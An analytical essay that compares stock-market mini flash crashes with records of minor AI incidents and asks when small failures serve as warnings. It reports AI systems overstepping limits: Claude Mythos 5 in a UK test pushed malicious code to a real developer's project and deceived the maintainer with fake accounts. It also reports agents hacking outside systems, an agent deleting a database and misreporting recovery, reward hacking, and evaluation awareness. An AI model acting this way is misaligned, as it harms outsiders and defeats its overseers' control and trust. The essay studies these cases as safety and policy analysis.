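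*US Market Structure, the SEC, and Shepard Tones* (2013), a post by Arnuk's firm, Themis Trading, makes the broader complaint that regulators study each flaw separately and find it small, while the flaws together make "quite a big mess". This is plausible, since a mistyped order, a thin order book and a sweep order can combine to cause a large fall. But the post lists about eight practices the firm dislikes without showing how they interact, and several, such as payments for retail investors' orders, have no obvious connection to sudden crashes. Berman's demand for a known cause is a fair answer to this part of the argument.

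### What the regulators changed

While Berman was arguing against the name, regulators and exchanges were introducing safeguards for single stocks:

| Measure | Date | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Single-stock circuit breakers | June 2010, replaced from April 2013 | Halted trading for five minutes after a 10% move within five minutes |
| End of stub quotes | December 2010 | Keeps market makers' quotes near the best national quote |
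| Market access rule | Adopted 2010 | Makes brokers check orders for errors before they reach an exchange |
| MIDAS | January 2013 | Lets SEC staff reconstruct events order by order |
| Limit up-limit down | From April 2013 | Prevents trades outside a moving price band |

The circuit breakers first covered stocks in the S&P 500, then the other large companies in the Russell 1000 index from September 2010, and all listed stocks from August 2011. For smaller companies, the price had to move by 30% or 50% to trigger a halt. All exchanges had to halt the stock together, which solved the competitive problem that Angel had described.

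The design was flawed because a halt came only after someone had traded at the bad price, and because one misreported trade could stop trading in a healthy company. Angel complained in December 2010 of "many false alarms".

Limit up-limit down avoids much of this by preventing the bad trade. Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $40 over the past five minutes and the band is 5%. No one can trade below $38 or above $42. A sell order with a mistyped limit of $4 stops at $38, and other traders have 15 seconds to respond. If buyers arrive, trading continues. If the price is still at the edge of the band, trading pauses for five minutes. Mistakes therefore usually pass without a halt, but a lasting price change triggers one. Cui and Gozluklu note that halts became much rarer under this system, except on 24 August 2015.

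The market access rule instead targets the trigger, by requiring brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that catch erroneous orders, including those of their customers. In his 2009 testimony, before the Flash Crash, Brigagliano had already described the risks of brokers letting clients trade under the broker's name without passing orders through the broker's systems.

### Discounting, or a response under another name?

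The first single-stock circuit breakers were the regulators' response to the Flash Crash of May 2010, in which hundreds of stocks and funds collapsed. Exchanges proposed the breakers that month and began using them on 11 June. Nanex didn't publish its yearly totals of mini flash crashes until November, so those totals could not have prompted them.

The SEC declined to treat small crashes as forecasts of a large one, but it used them to find out where its safeguards failed, and later measures drew on them. Berman used the 104 cases to argue that safeguards should distinguish a mistyped order from a real loss of liquidity, and said that the limit up-limit down plan did so. SEC staff kept studying such events after 2011. Markets Media's *SEC Has MIDAS Touch* gives a "mini flash crash", a term Berman had called misleading, as an example of what they reconstruct with the MIDAS system.

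The new measures addressed only the largest mini flash crashes. In 2007 and 2008, fewer than 2% of those in Braun and colleagues' sample exceeded 5%, so a 5% band would have affected almost none of them. The measures also did not stop a sweep order from emptying one exchange's book while better prices were available elsewhere. If thousands of 1% drops were a warning about thin or divided order books, regulators did not act on it and only limited how far the next fall could go.

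This was a reasonable choice if the small drops were harmless in themselves, and it did not require an agreed explanation. Angel had argued in 2009 that a shock absorber would help regardless of what had caused Dendreon's fall. Berman was right that some remedies depend on the cause, as the false alarms showed. But a limit on the size of a fall works whether the cause is a typing error, a faulty program or an empty order book. Uncertainty about causes was therefore a better reason to delay reforms of order routing than to delay a circuit breaker.

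### Quick recoveries and canceled trades

The small crashes left little to prompt a regulator to act. When the price recovers within seconds, only those who traded in between lose money. If the exchange then cancels the trades, they usually get their money back and have less reason to complain. The crash also disappears from some records people use to judge the market. Kissane's counts omit canceled trades, and the New York Stock Exchange's daily lows for the two utilities omit the crash.

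Canceling trades does not undo all the harm. Angel gave the example of an investor who buys shares during a malfunction and soon sells them. If the exchange cancels the purchase but not the sale, the investor has sold shares they don't own and must buy them back at the current price. This risk can also discourage traders from buying during a crash, when buyers are most needed.

### Who had an interest in which answer?

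Both sides of the dispute had something to gain. Nanex sold data and Themis handled orders for large investors, who often saw fast traders as a threat, so both stood to benefit if people believed the market was broken. Credit Suisse ran a large electronic trading business. The SEC had written the rules that critics blamed, and an automated trading firm had developed the agency's MIDAS system.

The industry also had better access to the regulator. The SEC held a public forum on market structure in June 2010. The Los Angeles Times' *At SEC forum, experts clash over high-speed trading’s role in ‘flash crash’* reports that Kaufman and one of the SEC's own commissioners, Luis Aguilar, criticized the panel as dominated by the financial industry. Aguilar said that foxes should not be the main consultants on how to build the henhouse. Two high-frequency trading firms warned at the forum that limits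 on trading speed would stifle innovation.

Industry influence may help explain why proposals to slow trading down made little progress, but it explains the rest of the regulators' response less well. The panelists, including those from the industry, generally supported circuit breakers. Berman defended rules that imposed new costs on brokers, and he told an audience of securities firms that there was "no excuse" for their mistakes.

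### Did crashes become normal?

Finally, people may have grown used to small crashes. Sociologists call this the normalisation of deviance, a term Diane Vaughan coined in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had found damaged seals on earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage easier to accept. According to the Foresight review, Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England warned in 2011 that small deviations in fast markets would come to seem normal while extreme crashes became more severe.

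Berman remarked in 2011 that the first single-stock halts had been serious news, but that by then there was "barely a mention" of them. His remark is some evidence that the halts had come to be seen as normal. Aguilar (2010) had objected to such an attitude less than three weeks after the Flash Crash, in the title of a speech, *Market Upheaval and Investor Harm Should Not be the New Normal*.

Berman also quoted the Foresight project's finding on normalisation, but thought it was hard to reconcile with another finding, that there was no direct evidence of high-frequency trading increasing volatility. The two are compatible, because fast trading could leave ordinary volatility unchanged, or even reduce it, and still make rare failures worse. The long calm periods between failures would then encourage people to trust the system too much.

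Normalisation can't explain why regulators did not treat mini flash crashes as warnings before May 2010. The Challenger engineers knew about the damaged seals and came to tolerate them, whereas the SEC did not know that mini flash crashes existed. Dendreon's collapse was known, but one case in a year is too few to make such crashes seem routine.

The idea of normalized deviance fits the period after 2010 better, though only partly. Standards usually slip when deviance becomes normal, but the standards for large moves in single stocks became stricter. People did come to accept frequent drops of 1% or 2%. These had never broken any rule, so it is debatable whether they were deviations at all.

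The public's loss of interest could likewise reflect either complacency or a justified belief that someone had investigated the halts and found ordinary causes. Themis Trading suspected complacency. When Berman used a Volkswagen that would not start to explain what "broken" means, the firm asked whether the car had been leaking oil or any warning lights had come on first. An official who had looked into each case could have answered that question for the stock market, and Berman's review was a start. But the SEC published his conclusions without the cases behind them, so outsiders could not tell whether the agency had investigated the halts properly or merely become used to them.

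## What do records of minor AI incidents show?

AI systems produce no public feed comparable to stock price feeds, which buyers could search for mini flash crashes and compare with what officials said. In late 2026, outsiders know about minor AI failures from news stories, developers' documents about their own models, and a few official investigations. Much of this information concerns agents, AI models that carry out long tasks by running commands and using websites with little supervision.

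### Lists compiled from the news

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue whose editors number each incident and attach news reports to it. In September 2026, the newest entry on its front page was Incident 1697, about a former police officer in California who reportedly used a license-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing. The number identifies the entry and is not the total number of incidents in the database.

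The database also includes the Flash Crash, as Incident 28, with 30 reports. One of these, AOL's *The 2010 Flash Crash* (2010), mainly blames rival exchanges and their inconsistent rules. The database therefore includes both a person misusing a working tool and a market failure that involved fairly simple trading programs. That breadth is reasonable in a database of harms, but it makes the total number of incidents hard to interpret. The Flash Crash also counts as one incident, although hundreds of stocks and funds collapsed that afternoon.

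The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards to give policymakers evidence for new rules. It gathers cases automatically from news articles. The OECD defines an incident as an event that has led to harm and a hazard as one that could plausibly lead to harm. The monitor can therefore include near misses, but only those reported in the news.

A narrower list, *AI Hacking Incidents*, covers cyberattacks in which attackers are known or credibly suspected to have used AI. It contained 289 on 17 November 2026:

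| Year | Reported attacks | AI did part of the attack itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

At this pace 2026 would end with about 200 attacks, two and a half times as many as 2025. But the compilers warn that they count published reports, which reflect only what people noticed and wrote up. They found only one independent publisher for 201 of the 289 attacks. The list also doesn't measure how much attackers used AI. If that use tripled from 2025 to 2026, each use became slightly less likely to lead to a reported attack.

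### System cards and reporting laws

When developers release a major new model, they usually publish a system card, a long document that describes how they tested the model and what they found. System cards record minor misconduct. For example, Anthropic's described one model that reasoned its way into price-fixing in a simulated business and another that searched a computer for users' credentials.

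The cards mostly report shares of test transcripts, so they have a denominator, but the meaning of the shares can be unclear. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model treated the situation as a test and this influenced a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the card gives little information about whether treating the situation as a test made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

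Two laws now require developers to report incidents to the authorities, but both set a high threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. An incident is serious if it leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. A separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of the high-risk rules, in most cases to December 2027 at the latest.

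California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most categories of reportable incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The office will publish anonymized summaries starting in 2027.

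A similar law for stock markets would have required a report on the flash crash of 6 May 2010, but on almost none of the thousands of mini flash crashes before it. Neither law would clearly have covered the best-documented AI incident of 2026, in which nobody was hurt and the model tried to deceive a stranger.

### The UK test of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. It gives an agent a simulated computer network and asks it to find a protected piece of data. In late July 2026, AISI was comparing an old network with a new one and ran seven models on them a total of 122 times.

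According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents ran on virtual machines isolated from the institute's other systems. But AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. Nobody had told the agents not to approach real people, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran.

The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. After its permitted attempts to solve the challenge failed, the model noticed that a machine in the simulated network contacted GitHub, a website where programmers share code (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). It picked out a project that it believed the machine downloaded software from. The project belonged to real developers unconnected to the test.

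Mythos 5 submitted a malicious change to the project's code. It created several fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who decides on such changes, to accept it. It also tried to plant hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools. An outside developer examined the change and warned that it was malicious. Mythos 5 then presented the problem as an honest mistake and tried to add the code again, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The maintainer refused the change.

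On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. They found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in ten of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute found no real-world harm, although some actions had a limited effect outside the test. It admitted that several cases only narrowly avoided harm, and that this depended on people being vigilant.

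### What the replays found

AISI then tried to find out whether Mythos 5 had mistaken real people for part of the exercise. The model had called them "personas" and written in its reasoning that they were simulated. When an agent's record of its work grows too long, the software replaces it with a summary, and the agent continues from there. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took such a summary from just before the attack, edited it, and let the model carry on. Another program supplied invented responses to the model's commands, so nothing reached the real internet.

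The researchers added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. When about four were included, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 included. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

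In the last result, a plain instruction stopped the attack in 22 of the 25 samples, whereas facts about who would be harmed hardly affected what the model did. Constantin's article opens by saying that Mythos 5 kept attacking after it "was told its targets were real", which reads as if this happened during the July test. The researchers supplied that information only in the replays, so an editor who relied on the article could easily record the incident wrongly.

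Six of the seven models in the replays, all but Anthropic's Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. This mismatch between answers and actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a mismatch in just three models.

In a second experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios of the same general kind and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

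| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

These percentages do not measure real-world rates. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the responses to its commands were fabricated, so it might behave differently on a real network. The newer Anthropic models often suspected that their conduct was being tested, though Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles when it held back, whereas Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack was harmful or out of scope.

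### Two explanations, and how they changed

AISI first attributed the behavior to its own mistakes as well as the model's persistence. In some runs, faulty instructions prohibited the intended solution, making the task nearly impossible within the rules. But the model also went out of bounds in some runs with correct instructions. AISI conceded that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access, which it had judged acceptable for earlier, weaker models.

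By October, AISI's researchers put more weight on the model itself. They described "motivated reasoning", in which it reached whatever conclusion allowed it to continue. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, whereas simple incompetence should produce errors in both directions. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the cause is training that rewards finishing tasks, but they call their evidence indirect because they know little about how Anthropic trained the model.

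Anthropic's view shifted in the same direction. In August the company said there was a need to discuss how to test capable agents safely, in a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In October it called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", meaning that the model did not reliably act as its developers intended.

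In July 2026 Anthropic reported three cases in which its models had broken into outsiders' systems during tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic at first described the cases as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had misread the evidence in their own favor. In one experiment, the company showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each response from an incident separately, without the rest of the task. The copies were much more likely to recognize that a system was real than the model had been during the attack.

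AISI and Anthropic still differ on why newer models attack less, though both explanations could be true. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, and found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. AISI can't rule out that the newer models are merely better at detecting when someone is testing them.

### Smaller failures in ordinary use

The July incident happened during a test with safeguards switched off. Failures in everyday use are usually more mundane and have various causes.

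In December 2025 an Amazon coding agent called Kiro deleted and rebuilt part of a live system, which interrupted a cost-tracking service for some customers in China for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported the outage two months later. Amazon blamed user error, because an engineer had broader access rights than intended. Those rights explain how the agent could delete the system but not why it did, and Amazon had an interest in defending its product.

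In early 2026, Microsoft's Copilot assistant summarized emails marked confidential from users' drafts and sent folders, although their employers had set up rules to prevent this. The model did what users asked, but the filter around it failed because of an error that Microsoft found in its code.

The model's own behavior played a larger part in July 2025, when an agent on the programming platform Replit deleted software investor Jason Lemkin's live database after he had told it to make no changes. The agent then wrongly reported that he could not restore the data. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, so the platform's design had evidently contributed too.

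Even these simple cases are hard to sort by cause, and secondary accounts make it harder. Mills (2026), in *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*, describes a coding agent that wiped a live database and its backups in nine seconds in April 2026, and counts this among the 19 actions that AISI logged. But all 19 took place in AISI's tests, between 25 and 28 July.

### Definitions, complete records and denominators

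Nanex applied three numerical conditions to every trade on every US exchange, and anyone could divide the result by the number of trading days. The AI records compare with this as follows:

| Record | Definition | What it covers | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanex's list | Three numerical conditions | All US stock trading | Trading days |
| AI Incident Database | Broad, applied by editors | Published reports | None |
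| OECD monitor | Actual or plausible harm | News articles | None |
| *AI Hacking Incidents* | Known or suspected use of AI | Published reports | None |
| System cards | Set by the developer | The developer's own tests | Test transcripts |
| AISI's July test | Actions beyond the test's scope | All the runs | 122 runs |
| Anthropic's search | Unauthorized access to outsiders' systems | Internal transcripts | 481 million transcripts |

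The counts in the news differ enormously because they use different units. AISI's test produced one incident, ten runs or 19 actions, depending on the unit. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) cites a September Axios report of at least tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI and other companies, most of which had caused no known harm. Without a definition of "incident", nobody can tell how many resemble the AISI case and how many are trivial.

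Incident counts are more informative when the total number of runs is known. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). The other five models never did in a combined 44 runs. If an event doesn't occur in n independent attempts, a common rule puts the upper limit of its true rate at about 3 ÷ n, or 7% here. So the 44 clean runs don't show that those models are safe, especially since each model accounts for only some of them.

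The runs were not fully independent either. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and included instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. Nine bad runs may therefore be partly the result of a few early ones.

The incident rate also depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model might have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six runs, or one run in 23,500. It later found a fourth incident in tests that the first search had missed, and then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million. This rate is almost 3,000 times lower, mainly because the wider search included so many transcripts with no sign of internet access.

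### Could anyone do for AI what Nanex did?

Anthropic's wider search of old logs comes closest. The company first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which reduced 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million. Its own model, Claude, then reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe.

A program can apply the first stage, like Nanex's rule, without judging anyone's intentions. The second stage requires someone to judge what the agent was allowed to do and how serious its actions were, and Anthropic set the severity threshold itself. Golub and Keane could check Nanex's list against another supplier's trade records, but outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's search.

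A rule for AI logs would work better if it were based on actions instead of explanations. In Anthropic's own tests, new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. Simple rules could flag an agent that deletes a live database or contacts an address outside an approved list. They would produce false alarms, since users often want an agent to do these things, but the counts would at least be comparable from month to month.

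Access is a harder problem. US exchanges have to publish their trades and best quotes, so Nanex only had to buy and store them. AI logs belong to developers, testers and the businesses that use agents, and often contain private or secret material. AISI could search its own past tests, and by August 2026 it had scanned about 40,000 transcripts with nearly four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. But these transcripts also come from tests. Anthropic's list of sources for its 481 million transcripts includes tests, training and the logs of subordinate agents, but not customers' sessions.

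METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has the widest known access of any outsider. Its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from beyond the period of the four incidents and lets employees share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. AISI is also giving METR its transcripts of the July incident. METR should then be able to check the two organizations' conclusions about particular cases, but counting incidents regularly would require permanent access to several companies' logs.

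No AI regulator has an equivalent of the SEC's MIDAS system. Even if a regulator required the large developers to keep and share their logs, the record would have gaps. Some business customers have contracts under which the developer stores nothing. And anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where they decide whether to keep logs.

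## When is a minor AI incident a warning?

Even complete logs would not be enough to determine which AI incidents are warnings. A warning shot is a smaller failure that reveals a danger clearly enough for people to act before a larger failure occurs. An incident that reveals a danger can still fail as a warning if nobody acts on it. Writers on AI risk disagree about how likely people are to act.

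### Will people act on small failures?

The machine-learning researcher David Krueger rejects the common belief that governments will do nothing about AI until a disaster kills people in *Warning shots*, an August 2026 post in his newsletter The Real AI. In his experience, concern about AI has grown for more than 15 years, and very fast since the start of 2026. He thinks most people are inattentive or confused about AI, not indifferent, so anything that draws attention to it helps, including open letters and lesser failures. One such failure was the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI agents under test hacked a website where developers share AI models. He adds that politicians have a personal reason to act, since an AI catastrophe could kill them too.

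His main historical example is nuclear weapons. Governments understood their power before anyone had detonated one, but responded by building them. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete disarmament, but they never agreed on the details. Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, raises the same difficulty. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents it as a shock that changed American institutions. It did change them, but the aim was to catch up with the Soviet Union. A frightening AI incident could also persuade a government to speed up its own AI program.

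There are reasons to expect small failures before large ones. *Preparing for a warning shot*, another post on the same forum, points out that AI systems have uneven abilities, so one might start something dangerous and be unable to finish it. Progress may also stall for a while, which would leave more time for small failures. Odd behavior in tests has already influenced the debate. The post does not call a high-profile warning shot likely.

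The opposing view is that people will explain such failures away. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". His example is Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that threatened users in early 2023. Some people saw a warning, while others saw a minor bug that Microsoft could easily patch. A warning shot by definition comes before anything terrible has happened, so people can always dismiss it as minor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, also doubt that people will heed a warning. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book, they call it a "fantasy" that a big enough shock would suddenly bring the world to its senses. They expect a response more like the one to COVID.

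People can also agree that something was a warning and disagree about what it warned of. In September 2026 CNN reported that the US military had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, after an AI chatbot misidentified materials on board. A source told CNN that this "almost started a war", according to Ruberry (2026), in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*. Commentators soon drew different lessons:

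- Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, both critics of the AI industry, took it as a sign that policymakers worry too much about hypothetical superintelligence and too little about unreliable AI in high-stakes settings. Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) summarizes their argument.
- The philosopher Émile Torres put it in a list of reasons to shut the systems down altogether (*AI Almost Started World War III with China*, 2026).
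- The journalist Joshua Keating saw in it the limits of keeping a "human in the loop" (*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, 2026).

Each lesson implies a different remedy. Slashdot's headline also dates the near miss to "last month", although it happened in the spring and CNN reported it in September. Slashdot noted that nobody had yet verified the story independently.

A third position is that the first serious failure may come without any useful warning. Krueger accepts this and uses it as a reason to act now. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes the moment when catastrophe becomes unavoidable from the catastrophe itself. People might not notice that moment, and a frightening event after it would come too late. The position is hard to test, because a lack of warnings is consistent with both a hidden danger and no danger.

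People disagree largely because they have different kinds of events in mind. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, another LessWrong post, suggests that an effective warning shot has to be plausible, early enough to allow a response, visceral and sudden. Mini flash crashes were extremely sudden and happened years before the Flash Crash of May 2010, but they made no impression because nobody felt them. The Flash Crash did make an impression, and exchanges had the first single-stock circuit breakers running about five weeks later.

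That speed also supports the view, largely shared by optimists and pessimists, that a shock is more useful to people who have prepared for it. Yudkowsky and Soares want to start organizing a response now so that it is ready if a warning comes. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, the campaigner Holly Elmore attacks the idea of waiting for small disasters to win the argument, writing that regulation "cannot be written in blood alone". James Angel had proposed an automatic halt for single stocks before the Flash Crash, so the SEC already had a workable idea when it needed one, though his letters may not have caused the new rule.

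The practical problem is deciding which incidents deserve preparation. In August 2026 a former counterterrorism and cyberdefense official wrote in the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* that the signs of danger are often visible but no one assembles them into a convincing picture. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on loss of control over AI proposes five warning levels, which rise as incidents move from research settings to everyday use and then become widespread. Such a scale would have handled mini flash crashes badly. Thousands of them occurred, in real markets from the start, so they would have ranked high, yet each did little harm and their number was falling before the large failure. The stock-market case suggests four questions to ask besides where incidents occur and how many there are.

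### Does it share a mechanism with the feared failure?

Gregg Berman of the SEC thought most mini flash crashes had different causes from the Flash Crash, and this was his best argument against the name. The same test applies to the July 2026 incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a stranger's project. Many people fear an AI system that evades its developers' control and does harm they can't stop. Mythos 5 ignored the limits of its task and deceived people to get around an obstacle, but staff stopped all the runs within an hour, so the incident provides little evidence about a system that resists being stopped.

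If the researchers who studied the incident are right, the common mechanism is training that rewards finishing a task by any means. The resulting behavior is usually called reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the developer intended, as when a coding model edits the tests its program is supposed to pass. This fault is minor in itself, but it becomes a warning if a model that learns to cheat in small ways also becomes more likely to do serious harm.

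*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm rose from 28% to 78% after OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models were trained on examples of cheating that did only minor harm. In another version, the training examples involved no oversight, and cheating that required evading oversight rose from 23% to 50%. However, all the tasks were artificial and had a similar structure, so the models may partly have learned to recognize a format. Cheating was also common without this training. Claude Sonnet 4.0, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini cheated successfully on more than half of the tasks that required both doing serious harm and evading oversight.

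Yudelson and Ivanov used a more realistic method in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, by trial and error on coding tasks where cheating was possible. Both models learned to cheat, and they also cheated on tasks with a different structure. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. But unlike models in some earlier experiments, neither went on to egregious misbehavior such as sabotage.

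Minor cheating is therefore good evidence that a model will cheat elsewhere, including where the stakes are higher. It is much weaker evidence that the model will turn against its developers, and how weak seems to depend on how the model was trained. The July incident with Mythos 5 is thus a warning about agents that break rules to finish a job, but treating it as a warning of a deliberate takeover requires a further argument.

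### How often does it happen, and out of how many chances?

Coding agents deleted live systems at Replit in July 2025 and at Amazon that December, and another wiped a database and its backups in April 2026. People outside the companies can't tell whether these three known cases in about nine months form a pattern, because they don't know how many times agents had the chance to do the same.

The number of incidents can rise while the rate per opportunity falls. If reported deletions of live databases triple in a year while the number of sessions in which an agent could delete one grows tenfold, the risk per session falls by 70%. The total harm still triples, which matters to the people who lose their data, but it would be wrong to conclude that agents are becoming more likely to delete a database when they can.

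A base rate for human programmers is also missing. They have been deleting live databases by mistake since long before coding agents existed. If agents do it less often per thousand changes than people do, the deletions are an ordinary risk of changing software, but if agents do it ten times as often, something about them needs fixing. A company that logs whether a person or an agent made each change could calculate both rates.

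Anyone counting incidents also has to decide which ones belong together. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), by researchers at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and The Future Society, uses real incidents to test rules for when an incident should trigger an international response. It says no earlier work had done this. It draws on the EU's rules for computer failures at financial firms, which allow several related incidents with the same root cause to count together. Under such a rule, three deletions that are each too small to report might cross the threshold as a group.

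Pooling incidents by cause would also correct the opposite error, which is counting one disturbance several times. Braun and colleagues recorded eight mini flash crashes within one second in the shares of six energy companies, which looks more like one disturbance than eight. But pooling requires knowing the cause, and outsiders often have only the companies' first explanations.

### What happens when many systems act together?

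High-frequency traders tended to soften extreme price moves in single stocks but worsen them when several stocks moved at once. AI agents may likewise behave differently in a group than alone.

The Hugging Face incident is the obvious AI case to examine because Torres describes the attackers as a "swarm" of agents. Torres attributes the hack to OpenAI removing guardrails from the agents under test and putting them in a faulty sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off outside systems. Both causes would have applied equally to a single agent. So although a group of agents broke out and attacked a real company, the incident doesn't show that being in a group changed what they did.

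To find out whether agents attack more often in larger groups, researchers could give the same task and the same faulty sandbox to one agent, then to ten and to a hundred, and compare the number of attacks per agent. If the rate stays level, the risk grows only with the number of agents, but if it rises, tests of single agents understate the danger. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests in July, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left on GitHub, which hints that the rate may rise.

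Copies of one model can also fail together without communicating. Suppose a company has an agent's work checked by two monitors, and each of the three makes a certain dangerous mistake with probability p. The probability that all three make it is

p³ if their mistakes are independent, and p if they always make the same ones.

If p is 1%, the chance is one in a million or one in a hundred. Real systems fall somewhere between, but copies of the same model given the same misleading evidence are probably closer to one in a hundred. Johnson and colleagues' crowding theory is poorly supported for stocks, but it may describe AI agents better, since thousands of them can run on the same model.

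### Does the stated cause explain the damage?

When companies attribute an incident to "user error", they usually identify what triggered it. The trigger may have little to do with how bad the incident got, as with the stocks that collapsed after a typing mistake.

At a high school in Baltimore County in October 2025, AI software that looks for guns in camera footage mistook a student's bag of Doritos for a weapon. According to the Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police* (2026), school officials looked at the footage, recognized the bag and canceled the alert within about two minutes, but police still came. Four students have since sued, alleging that at least six patrol cars arrived, that some officers had drawn their guns, and that police handcuffed and searched them.

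The software raised a false alert, and people caught the mistake, but it still led to an armed response because the cancellation did not stop the police. A state education inspector found that the school had failed to settle who had authority to do what, and that the principal had apparently never been trained on the tool. A better detector would make fewer mistakes, but it would leave that weakness in place for the next false alert, whether it came from a camera or a frightened caller.

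The Chinese ship incident raises the same issue with far more at stake. Chatbots often misidentify things, but it is alarming that this wrong answer got far enough through a military organization for it to prepare an interception. Keating contrasts this with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was false and did not pass it on. Both organizations had people in the loop, but a person only reduces the danger if they have the time, information and authority to disbelieve the machine.

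An investigator should ask what would have happened if the same trigger had occurred elsewhere in the system or on a worse day. If little would have happened, fixing the trigger may be enough. But if many different triggers would have had the same result, the incident is a warning about whatever amplified them.

### Escaping by luck

Psychologists have studied how people react when luck alone prevents a disaster, and their results are discouraging for anyone who hopes that near misses will teach caution. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a fictional manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. The manager cut corners under time pressure. Participants read one of three endings:

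| Ending | What happened |
|---|---|
| Success | The mission went well |
| Near miss | A flaw caused a problem, but by luck the mission survived |
| Failure | The same flaw caused a problem, and the mission was lost |

The manager made the same decisions each time, but participants rated the manager who had been lucky about as highly as the one whose mission went smoothly, and both significantly higher than the one who lost the spacecraft. Students and NASA staff both made this mistake.

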